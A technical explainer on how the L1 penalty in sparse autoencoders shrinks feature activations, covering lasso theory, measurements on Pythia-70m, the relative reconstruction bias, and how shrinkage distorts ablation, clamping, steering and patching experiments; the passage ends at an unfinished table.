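# Correcting shrinkage bias before drawing causal conclusions from feature activations

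## Sparse autoencoders, feature interventions and the problem of shrinkage

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, look for directions that correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. They test whether a direction does so by removing or amplifying it and observing what the model does. The original method for training these autoencoders produces strengths that are too low. This bias, called shrinkage, affects every experiment that uses those strengths to set the size of its interventions. Statisticians have known about the same bias in regression since at least the 1990s and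 have several corrections for it.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. In a large model, $n$ is in the thousands, but the model appears to represent millions of distinct concepts.

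Many entries of the activation vector are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Most work on sparse autoencoders therefore starts from two conjectures. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations rather than to single entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model uses far more of these directions than it has dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the extra ones must overlap a little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a model can still store and read out exponentially many features, provided that few of them are active on any one input.

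When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up part of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds about 0.31. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a tighter case, in which two on-off features share a single number. One adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout, which replaces negative values with zero, recovers both features perfectly unless both are on, because the number is then 0, the same as when both are off.

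It is unsettled whether superposition occurs in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. Its encoder turns the activation vector into $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $n$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Because of the ReLU, every entry of $f$ is zero or positive. The entry $f_i$ is the feature activation of feature $i$, where a feature is simply one learned direction of the autoencoder, whether or not anybody can say what it means. The decoder multiplies each activation by the direction $d_i$ of its feature, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results:

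$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the difference between the activation and the reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. The L0 is the number of non-zero entries of $f$, usually averaged over many inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The reconstruction error therefore contained up to 35% of the variance, which matters when researchers edit features.

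Training has to make the reconstruction accurate and $f$ sparse at the same time. The standard loss, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the L1 norm of $f$, which adds up the absolute values of its entries. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

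Researchers want to keep the number of active features small, so the natural penalty is that count, L0. But the count does not change when an activation moves from 3 to 2.9. It jumps only when an activation reaches zero, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Solving the selection problem exactly is also impractical because it is combinatorial and NP-hard, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) note in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The L1 norm is a workable substitute. Its penalty has slope $\lambda$ for every positive activation, large or small, so a feature that reduces the squared error by less than $\lambda$ per unit of activation goes all the way to zero. A penalty on squares would leave it small but nonzero.

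The same constant slope also applies to features that should be active. An activation of 10 is penalised ten times as much as an activation of 1, although each counts as one active feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoder's two roles, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. The penalty is necessary for detection but only adds bias to the estimates. For any fixed set of active features, training can lower the loss by shrinking the activations slightly and accepting a slightly worse reconstruction. In their simplest example, with one feature of strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the activation that minimises the loss is one half.

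Training can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser. If it halves the encoder's output for a feature and doubles the length of the feature's decoder direction, the product $f_i d_i$ and the reconstruction stay the same, but the penalty on that feature halves. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, but multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction and call that product the feature activation. Under either convention, a feature activation of 3 means a displacement of length 3 in the space of activations. Without such a convention, the size of $f$ would be arbitrary, and there would be no basis for calling it too low.

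### The lasso, and what a true coefficient presupposes

If the directions are fixed, finding the $f$ that minimises the loss for a single activation vector $x$ is a regression problem. The $n$ entries of $x$ are the observations, the $m$ directions are the predictors and the feature activations are the coefficients. Because there are more predictors than observations, ordinary least squares does not give a unique set of coefficients. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed minimising the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below a constant. Adding an L1 penalty with a matching value of $\lambda$ gives the same solution.

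Lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero, and it shrinks the coefficients of the variables it keeps. Of two older methods, best-subset selection only selects variables, and ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, only shrinks coefficients.

The analogy between the two methods is close but not exact. A lasso solver works on each vector until it reaches the optimum, while a sparse autoencoder computes its answer in one pass, through one linear map and one ReLU. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore describe its training as an attempt to approximate the lasso. The encoder may miss the best sparse solution for its own directions, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the amortization gap. So theorems about the lasso hold for $f$ only approximately, and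 an activation can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the penalty. One argument for keeping the encoder this simple is that the language model itself might be unable to use a feature that only an iterative solver could read. Shi and colleagues observe that this argument has not been tested empirically.

To call $f$ too low is to compare it with something. The usual standard is the true coefficient $a$, the strength that a feature would have if the activation really were a sparse sum of the right directions:

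$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, d_i + \text{noise}, \quad \text{with few non-zero } a_i$$

The shortfall is then $s = a - f$. In synthetic data, the experimenter chooses $a$ and can compute $s$ exactly, but in a language model nobody observes $a$, and the equation may be false.

The activations in $f$ may fail to measure a concept's strength for several reasons. Some concepts may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues, cited in the survey by Shi and colleagues, found that models arrange days, months and years around circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though others suspect that correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same result. Other concepts may be single directions, but the autoencoder may have learned different ones. It may split one concept across several narrow features, or a specific feature may activate in place of a general one. Either way, no single entry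 of $f$ corresponds to the concept's strength. Good test scores do not rule this out. Korznikov and colleagues, also cited in the survey, built autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, and these scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Even when the directions are right, the coefficients may be unrecoverable. In the example of two features sharing one number, no method can recover their coefficients when the features cancel.

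Part of the complaint about shrinkage holds whatever the model's real features are. If enlarging every reconstruction by the same factor would reduce the squared error, then the activations are too low as measured by the autoencoder's own reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that a faithful and interpretable sparse decomposition would be useful even if superposition turned out to be wrong. But the claim that a particular feature's activation of 4 should have been 5 requires a stronger assumption.

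### Intervening on features

Feature activations are observations, and a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. Templeton and colleagues make this point about the texts on which a feature fires, and they and others intervene on features for this reason.

Zero-ablation sets a feature's activation to zero and runs the rest of the model. If a behaviour disappears, the researcher concludes that the feature was necessary for it. Mean-ablation replaces the activation with the feature's average over a dataset, and supports the narrower claim that the behaviour requires the feature to differ from its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value for a model's components. This objection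 is weaker for sparse features than for whole components, because a sparse feature is zero on most inputs.

Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value, often far above its natural range. It supports the claim that the feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a code-error feature at three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. When they clamped the same feature at minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. They took such results as compelling evidence that their interpretations of the features match how the model uses them.

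They split the activation into the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, change one feature in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. Otherwise every intervention would also discard whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the same procedure and describe it as a causal experiment. They choose a separate clamping value for each feature, from a range of 100 to 575, because they do not expect one value to work for every feature.

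Additive steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the activation, regardless of the feature's current strength. It supports the claim that moving along this direction pushes the output towards the concept, and varying the multiple shows how far. The direction need not come from an autoencoder. In seven cases where clamping had worked, Templeton and colleagues also tried adding the difference between the model's average activations on a few examples with the concept and a few without it. This was similarly effective in two of the seven.

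Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If a patch from the first run moves the second answer from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers use the term "activation patching" in different ways, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to reserve it for such swaps between inputs, which excludes ablation and steering. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the copy matters. Patching from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. Neither result extends beyond the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

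All of these methods can mislead even with perfect measurements. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, removing only one does not change it. Some models also have backup components that become active when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small ablation effect is therefore ambiguous even without shrinkage.

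Shrinkage makes ablation less complete, because ablation removes only the activation that the encoder computed and leaves the shortfall in the reconstruction error. Shrinkage also affects the units of clamping, since a feature's "maximum" is the largest activation the encoder computed for it. Templeton and colleagues list shrinkage among the limitations of their work and believe that it significantly harms the performance of sparse autoencoders.

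Some causal claims are more vulnerable to shrinkage than others. If a model started talking about bridges when a feature was clamped, that remains true whatever the correct units were. Claims about amounts are more vulnerable, such as that one feature matters twice as much as another, that removing a feature has almost no effect, or that the output changes by a certain amount per unit of a feature's true coefficient (the response slope $g$). If $f$ is too low, which of the conclusions drawn from it are wrong, and how can they be corrected?

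## How the L1 penalty lowers feature activations, and by how much

In the simplest case, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active feature, so weaker features lose a larger percentage of their activation. Multiplying all the activations by a single number therefore can't correct them, and comparisons between features may not hold. When features overlap, the amount subtracted differs from feature to feature, and some activations come out too high.

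### One active feature

Suppose that only one feature is active on an input, with true coefficient $a$, and that there is no noise. The activation vector is then $x = b + a\,d$, where $d$ has length 1. If the autoencoder has learned the right direction, its reconstruction is $b + f d$, and the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

Raising $f$ a little reduces the squared error at the rate $2(a - f)$ and increases the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The two rates are equal at $f = a - \lambda/2$, which is the minimum. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the penalty grows faster than the error falls from the very start, so the best activation is zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

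$$f = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Hard thresholding also sets everything below a cutoff to zero, but leaves the rest unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 1$, the formula gives the activation of one half in the example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The loss is $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$, whereas the correct activation of 1 would give a loss of 1.

Above the threshold, the shortfall $s = a - f$ is always $\lambda/2$. A constant loss is a small fraction of a strong activation and a large fraction of a weak one, as these values for $\lambda = 0.8$ show:

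| True coefficient $a$ | Feature activation $f$ | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% |

If the penalty lowers activations by 0.4, differences between activations above that threshold are still correct, since 10 and 4 differ by 6 and so do 9.6 and 3.6. Ratios are wrong, and a feature that is really four times as strong as another (4 against 1) appears six times as strong (3.6 against 0.6). Counts of the inputs on which a feature is active are too low, because the feature seems absent wherever its true coefficient is below 0.4.

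Noise in the activation vector does not change this shrinkage much. With noise, $a$ in the formula becomes the projection of $x - b$ onto $d$, which is sometimes above the true coefficient and sometimes below it. Averaging over many inputs cancels these errors for a strong feature, but the $\lambda/2$ shrinkage remains.

If the offset $b$ is fixed, how often the feature occurs does not affect the shortfall. A feature that is active with the same strength on a fraction $p$ of inputs has an average loss of $p$ times the expression above, which has the same minimum. If training also adjusts $b$, the shortfall in one dimension becomes $\lambda/(2(1-p))$, which is about 1% larger than $\lambda/2$ for a feature that is active on 1% of inputs.

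The shortfall is $\lambda/2$ only for the loss as written here. Researchers write the loss in several ways, so a penalty coefficient from a paper is little help in predicting shrinkage without that paper's loss function. Wright and Sharkey (2024) give the shortfall as $cd/2$, where $c$ is their penalty coefficient and $d$ is the dimension of the activation, called $n$ here. They divide the squared error by the dimension, so their loss is $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2/n + c\sum f_i$. Multiplying this loss by $n$ does not move its minimum and gives the form used here with $\lambda = cn$, so the two results agree. In their experiments $c$ was 0.002 and $n$ was 512, so $\lambda$ was 1.024 and the predicted shortfall was 0.512. Chaudhry and colleagues instead multiply the squared error by one half, which makes the shortfall equal to their coefficient.

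### Several active features

On real inputs, dozens or hundreds of features are active together, and their directions overlap. Let $A$ be the support, the set of features active on one input. Let $D_A$ be the matrix with their directions as columns, and let $G = D_A^\top D_A$ be its Gram matrix. The entry of $G$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the cosine of the angle between directions $i$ and $j$, so the diagonal entries are all 1.

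If the lasso finds the correct support and there is no noise, the reconstruction error is $D_A s$, where $s$ is now the vector of shortfalls. Its squared length is $s^\top G s$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations $a_i - s_i$. The loss as a function of $s$ is therefore

$$s^\top G s + \lambda \sum_{i \in A} (a_i - s_i)$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $2Gs = \lambda \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If no active direction is a combination of the others, $G$ has an inverse and

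$$s = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, G^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

As long as every activation stays above zero, the shortfalls depend only on $\lambda$ and the angles between the active directions. As with a single feature, they don't depend on the true coefficients. Geometrically, the equation $Gs = (\lambda/2)\mathbf{1}$ means that the reconstruction error, which contains the missing strength, has a projection of exactly $\lambda/2$ onto each active direction.

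For two features with cosine $\rho$, both shortfalls are

$$s_1 = s_2 = \frac{\lambda/2}{1 + \rho}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, each feature loses $0.4/1.5 = 0.267$, compared with 0.4 if it were alone or if its partner were perpendicular to it. When two features point partly the same way, the errors from lowering their activations add up, so the loss reaches its minimum at a smaller reduction than it would for perpendicular features. When they point partly in opposite ways, the errors partly cancel and the reduction is larger. At $\rho = -0.5$, each feature loses 0.8. A feature with the same true strength on two inputs can therefore have different activations only because different features are active with it.

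With three features, the shortfalls can differ, and some can be negative. Take two perpendicular directions and a third between them that has a cosine of 0.6 with each. If all three features have true coefficient 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.571 for each outer feature and $-0.286$ for the middle one, so the activations are 0.429, 0.429 and 1.286. The middle feature is too strong because increasing it replaces part of both outer features, which reduces the total penalty. The sum of the shortfalls is always positive because the inverse of $G$ is positive definite, so "shrinkage" accurately describes the total activation but not necessarily each feature's activation.

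The same geometry can turn on a feature that should be off. For example, the middle feature could have a true coefficient of 0 while the three directions stay the same. If that feature stayed off, the error would be 0.4 along each outer direction, and the error's projection onto the middle direction would be $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. A feature stays off only if this projection is at most $\lambda/2$, which is 0.4 here, so the middle feature turns on with an activation of 0.286. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the false activation but does not remove it, because the projection and the threshold are both proportional to $\lambda$. The false activation disappears only if the cosine between the middle direction and each outer direction is at most 0.5.

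Such conditions, which limit how much an inactive feature may overlap with the active ones, are called irrepresentability conditions. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the crowded dictionaries of language models necessarily violate the standard one. If they are right, the formula for $s$ describes only part of the error the L1 penalty causes, because it assumes the correct set of active features.

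### Why a trained encoder departs from the lasso

These results describe the exact minimum for each input, which the encoder's single pass only approximates. If all the feature directions were perpendicular, one pass could compute the minimum exactly, because an encoder whose weights are the feature directions and whose offsets are all $-\lambda/2$ computes $\max(d_i \cdot (x - b) - \lambda/2,\ 0)$, the soft-thresholding formula. But $m$ is much larger than $n$, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

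For the pair of features with cosine 0.5, the lasso subtracts 0.4 from a feature that is active alone and 0.267 from each feature when both are active. An encoder can separate the two features even though their directions overlap, but it has only one offset per feature, so it must subtract the same amount in both situations. If the first feature alone, the second alone and both together are equally common, and the encoder separates them perfectly, the offset that minimises the average loss is 0.32. This is too small when one feature is active and too large when both are. The shortfall therefore depends on how often features occur together, even though it does not depend on how often an isolated feature occurs.

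When there are more features than dimensions, an encoder of this kind cannot separate the features perfectly. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for inputs with up to $K$ active features, where $K$ is at least 2. They assumed that the directions are spread out well enough for a sparse solver to recover the coefficients from $n$ numbers. The encoder fails because its $m$ outputs before the ReLU are a linear function of only $n$ numbers, so they lie in an $n$-dimensional subspace, while the correct coefficient vectors span all $m$ dimensions. Setting negative values to zero cannot make up the difference for every coefficient vector. The proof shows that no such encoder works for every possible sparse input, but one may still do well on the inputs that are common in practice.

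In synthetic tests with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input, O'Neill and colleagues trained different encoders on the true coefficients. Encoders with a hidden layer outperformed the standard one once they were large enough. Encoder errors of this type can make activations too high or too low, so they are distinct from shrinkage, but a trained autoencoder has both.

Chaudhry and colleagues add that the lasso solution is hard for an encoder to reproduce when active directions nearly coincide. A slight change in $x$ can then shift the best coefficients a great deal, and an encoder with weights of ordinary size cannot reproduce such large shifts. They argue that training therefore pushes the affected features below the ReLU's threshold, where they no longer receive a gradient and stay off permanently.

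The penalty also influences which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose that two perpendicular features always occur together at strength 1. Representing them separately incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single direction halfway between them, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by merging the two. Neither feature then has its own activation to compare with its true coefficient.

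### Measurements on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey tested how much of this simple theory holds in Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters, which was very small by 2024 standards. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the residual stream, making six passes over 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 13 to 81 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

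They first measured the ratio of each reconstruction's length to its input's length. The average was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last. A constant reduction in activation could explain this difference if features in the last layer were much stronger, because the reduction would be a smaller fraction of their activation, but the ratios alone cannot confirm this.

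To study individual features, they kept the encoder fixed, retrained the decoder without the penalty and recorded how much each feature's contribution grew. If the true coefficient is $a$, the theory predicts growth by a factor of $a/(a - \lambda/2)$, which is largest for weak features. Consistent with this, the correlation between the growth factor and the logarithm of a feature's average strength was $-0.710$ in the fifth layer, excluding features that almost never fired. The theory also predicts that the absolute increase does not depend on strength. The correlation between the two was only $-0.078$, but it rose to $0.378$ when they controlled for frequency.

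The theory predicts no relation between the growth factor and how often a feature fires, but frequent features needed a larger correction than rare ones. The growth factor's correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.786, the strongest in the analysis. Controlling for strength reduced it only to 0.652, and the correlation for the absolute increase was still 0.569. The adjustment of $b$ described above has an effect in this direction, but it is far too small to explain the result for features that fire on a few percent of tokens. Features that often occur together might contribute, since their shortfalls depend on each other. Wright and Sharkey also discuss a source of error unrelated to the penalty.

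### Regression dilution

When the predictor in a regression contains random error, the estimated slope is too close to zero, an effect statisticians call regression dilution. It affects sparse autoencoders because the encoder measures a feature's true coefficient plus interference, the contributions of other features that overlap with the direction the encoder reads.

Suppose that the encoder reads $z = a + u$, where the interference $u$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $a$, and that the feature activation is $f = wz$ for some weight $w$. There is no penalty, and the other features reconstruct their own share of the activation vector correctly. Training then minimises the average of $(a - wz)^2$ over all tokens, and the best weight is

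$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[u^2]}$$

This $w$ is below 1 whenever there is any interference. Raising $w$ to 1 would make the activation correct on average when the feature is present, but it would also amplify the interference on every token and increase the total error.

Shrinkage is greatest for rare features. A feature with strength 3 on 1% of tokens has $\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 0.09$. If $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ is 0.01, the weight is 0.9. If the same feature occurs on only 0.1% of tokens, $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ falls to 0.009 and the weight to 0.47, so the encoder loses more than half of the feature's strength even though $\lambda$ is zero. A ReLU with a negative offset blocks much of the interference on tokens where the feature is absent, so real encoders should shrink features less than this linear calculation suggests. But the offset also lowers activations on tokens where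 the feature is present, unless larger weights compensate.

Dilution alone would make rare features the most underestimated, but Wright and Sharkey found that frequent features needed the larger correction. They expected not to see dilution in their measurements, because it arises in the encoder and they retrained only the decoder. Dilution could still have affected the result, because retraining the decoder is itself a regression with the feature activation as the predictor, and false activations dilute that regression's slope too.

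Suppose a feature has a true coefficient of 2 but an activation of 1.5, so the right correction is a factor of 1.33. If one in five of its activations is false, meaning the feature fires at 1.5 when it is absent, the factor that minimises the squared error is only 1.07. Rare features probably have a higher share of false activations, so they would receive smaller corrections whatever their true shortfall. That would fit the correlation with frequency, but Wright and Sharkey did not test this explanation. If it is right, their correction factors understate the shrinkage of rare features.

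### The relative reconstruction bias

The ratio of lengths that Wright and Sharkey used is below 1 even for an imperfect autoencoder with no shrinkage. To avoid this problem, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$, which is the inverse of the single factor by which all reconstructions should be multiplied to minimize the squared error. A value below 1 indicates shrinkage. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.8, multiplying every reconstruction by 1.25 would minimize the error. If $\gamma$ is 1, no rescaling would reduce it.

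*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) contains a full derivation of the formula, which takes only a few steps. Write $A$ for the average squared length of the reconstructions (no longer the support), $C$ for that of the inputs and $D$ for that of the reconstruction errors. Let $B$ be the average dot product of reconstruction and input. If $r$ is the rescaling factor, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 = r^2 A - 2rB + C$$

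This is a parabola in $r$ with its minimum at $r = B/A$, so $\gamma = A/B$. Setting $r = 1$ in the same equation gives $D = A - 2B + C$. Solving for $B$ and substituting it yields

$$\gamma = \frac{A}{B} = \frac{2A}{A + C - D}$$

Researchers usually track all three averages on the right during training anyway, so $\gamma$ costs almost nothing to compute.

The formula also shows why the plain ratio is a flawed measure of shrinkage. If an autoencoder is unbiased, $\gamma = 1$ and therefore $A = C - D$. The squared length of its reconstructions is smaller than that of its inputs by exactly the squared length of the error, as in Pythagoras's theorem, because the error is on average perpendicular to the reconstruction. If the reconstructions have 65% of the inputs' squared length, the ratio of lengths is about $\sqrt{0.65} = 0.81$ even without shrinkage.

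Results from Pythia-70m confirm that this matters in practice. Chaudhry and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on the model's third layer and divided the average size of the reconstructions by that of the inputs. One kind, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no penalty on their size. With 128 active features it explained 90.4% of the variance, and its ratio was 0.954. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951, so imperfect reconstruction can explain the whole gap. (The comparison is rough, because they measured size by adding absolute values instead of squares.)

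For an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about 22 active features, they report a loss of about 25%. TopK explained 68% of the variance with 16 active features and 76% with 32. By the same calculation, unbiased autoencoders that accurate would produce reconstructions 13% to 18% shorter than their inputs, so perhaps half or more of the 25% is not shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's figures need a similar correction, because the ratios in the first five layers were still only between 0.92 and 0.98 after they retrained the decoder without the penalty.

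Shrinkage remains under the better measure, but its size varies widely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found $\gamma$ below 1 for autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, and it fell further as they raised $\lambda$. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) computed $\gamma$ for two small models that predict moves in board games, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The models had the same architecture, with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, and the autoencoders read the same layer in both. $\gamma$ was about 0.98 for chess and about 0.80 for Othello, so the best rescaling would enlarge the reconstructions by about 2% for chess and 25% for Othello.

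Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the models or the data distributions may be responsible, but they test neither. They also warn that $\gamma$ becomes unstable for autoencoders with almost no active features. One cannot predict their values from $\lambda/2$, because their loss uses the length of the reconstruction error instead of its square. For a single feature and $\lambda$ below 1, minimizing that loss leaves the activation too low by $\lambda$ times the length of the whole error. Shrinkage then depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs everything else, and it is zero if the rest of the reconstruction is perfect. Whatever the cause, a value of $\gamma$ from one model is a poor guide to its value in another, even when the architectures match.

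### Individual features behind the average

A single number for the whole autoencoder, such as $\gamma$, omits most of the information needed to study one feature. If the active features are perpendicular and the offset $b$ is zero, $\gamma$ is an average of the ratios $f_i/a_i$ weighted by $f_i a_i$, so strong features dominate it. Take three perpendicular features with true coefficients 10, 1 and 0.5, and let $\lambda$ be 0.8. Their activations are 9.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.957, which suggests a loss of about 4%. The strongest feature has lost 4%, but the others have lost 40% and 80%. Dividing all activations by $\gamma$ gives 10.03, 0.63 and 0.10, which makes the strong feature slightly too high and barely changes the weak ones.

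The offset $b$ can also hide shrinkage, because it is part of every reconstruction and the penalty does not apply to it. If a model's activation vectors share a large common component, $b$ can reproduce that component at full size and bring $\gamma$ close to 1 while the features shrink as much as before. This might explain some of the difference between chess and Othello.

A more direct test keeps the set of active features fixed and re-estimates their strengths without the penalty. Bal (2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) found that in a small synthetic model, this raised activations by 22.5% on average for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, but changed them by only $-0.05\%$ for a TopK autoencoder. The 22.5% figure is still an average, so it can hide features whose activations were too high to begin with, like the middle one of the three overlapping directions.

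$\gamma$ does not measure regression dilution. The diluted weight already minimises the squared error, so no rescaling can improve it. In the example of the feature that occurs on 0.1% of tokens, a true coefficient of 3 produces an average activation of about 1.4, yet $\gamma$ for that feature is exactly 1.

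## What shrinkage does to ablation and steering experiments

Subtracting a feature's shrunken activation leaves part of the feature in the model, so ablation makes the feature look less important than it is. Because the L1 penalty shrinks weak features proportionally more, ablation can also rank two features in the wrong order. If a behaviour stops only when a feature falls below some threshold, ablation can miss the effect entirely. Steering by a fixed amount avoids these errors. In several published experiments, removing or amplifying features did surprisingly little. Shrinkage may have contributed to some of these results, but the researchers did not test for it.

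### How each intervention changes the true coefficient

Suppose that the active features are perpendicular, the encoder finds the correct support and there is no noise. The reconstruction then contains $f\,d$ for each active feature, and the reconstruction error contains the missing $s\,d$. Researchers often keep that error when they edit a feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen do by adding it back to the edited reconstruction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes ablation as subtracting $f\,d$ from the residual stream. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which examines models that control robots, adds the decoded difference between the edited and the original activations. The three procedures are equivalent, because everything except the edit cancels out. If the edit changes the activation of one feature from $f$ to $c$, the activation vector becomes

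$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d$$

and the feature's true coefficient changes from $a$ to $a + c - f = c + s$.

Zero-ablation is the case $c = 0$, so it leaves a coefficient of $s$. If a model output changes by $g$ per unit of the coefficient, removing the feature completely would change the output by $g a$, but the researcher measures only $g f$. The other interventions follow from the same equation:

| Intervention | Intended coefficient | Actual coefficient |
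|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | $s$ |
| Clamping to $c$ | $c$ | $c + s$ |
| Multiplying the activation by $\alpha$ | $\alpha a$ | $\alpha a - (\alpha - 1)s$ |
| Adding $k$ times the direction | $a + k$ | $a + k$ |
| Patching from a prompt with coefficient $a'$ and shortfall $s'$ | $a'$ | $a' + s - s'$ |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar a$ | $\bar a + (1 - p)s$ |

Clamping overshoots if $c$ is meant as a true coefficient, but researchers usually take $c$ from observed activations, which are too low. If they clamp a feature to its highest observed activation, $a_{\max} - s$, on a token where it is already active, the two errors cancel and the coefficient becomes exactly $a_{\max}$. On a token where the feature is absent, clamping does not overshoot, so the coefficient is too low by $s$.

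Additive steering does not use $f$, so shrinkage does not affect a fixed dose. It does affect the dose when researchers set it as a multiple of an observed activation. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) adds or subtracts twice a feature's peak activation. With a shortfall of 0.4, a feature whose true peak is 10 would receive a dose of 19.2 instead of 20, but a feature whose true peak is 1 would receive 1.2 instead of 2. The paper uses JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, so this example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a criticism of the paper's doses.

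Patching a feature's activation from one prompt into another cancels a constant shortfall if the feature is active in both prompts, because then $s = s'$. In practice, the feature is often active in only one, since researchers tend to choose pairs of prompts that differ in the concept. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) uses "installation" for patching from a prompt that shows a behaviour into one that does not, and "removal" for the reverse. If the feature is active only in the prompt that shows the behaviour, installation adds $f'$ instead of $a'$, and removal leaves $s$ behind. Both underestimate a linear effect by the same amount.

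In mean-ablation, the replacement value is also too low. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the replacement value as one of six choices that define an ablation. Let $\bar a$ be the feature's average true coefficient over a dataset and $p$ the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Its average activation is $\bar a - ps$. Substituting this for $f$ on an input where the feature is active gives a coefficient of $\bar a - ps + s$, the last entry in the table. The shortfall cancels if the feature is always active, but 99% of it remains if the feature is active on only 1% of inputs, which makes mean-ablation almost as incomplete as zero-ablation.

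### Two features in the wrong order

Take two perpendicular features, A and B, that are active on the same input. Both have a shortfall of 0.4. B is stronger, but the output is more sensitive to A.

| | A | B |
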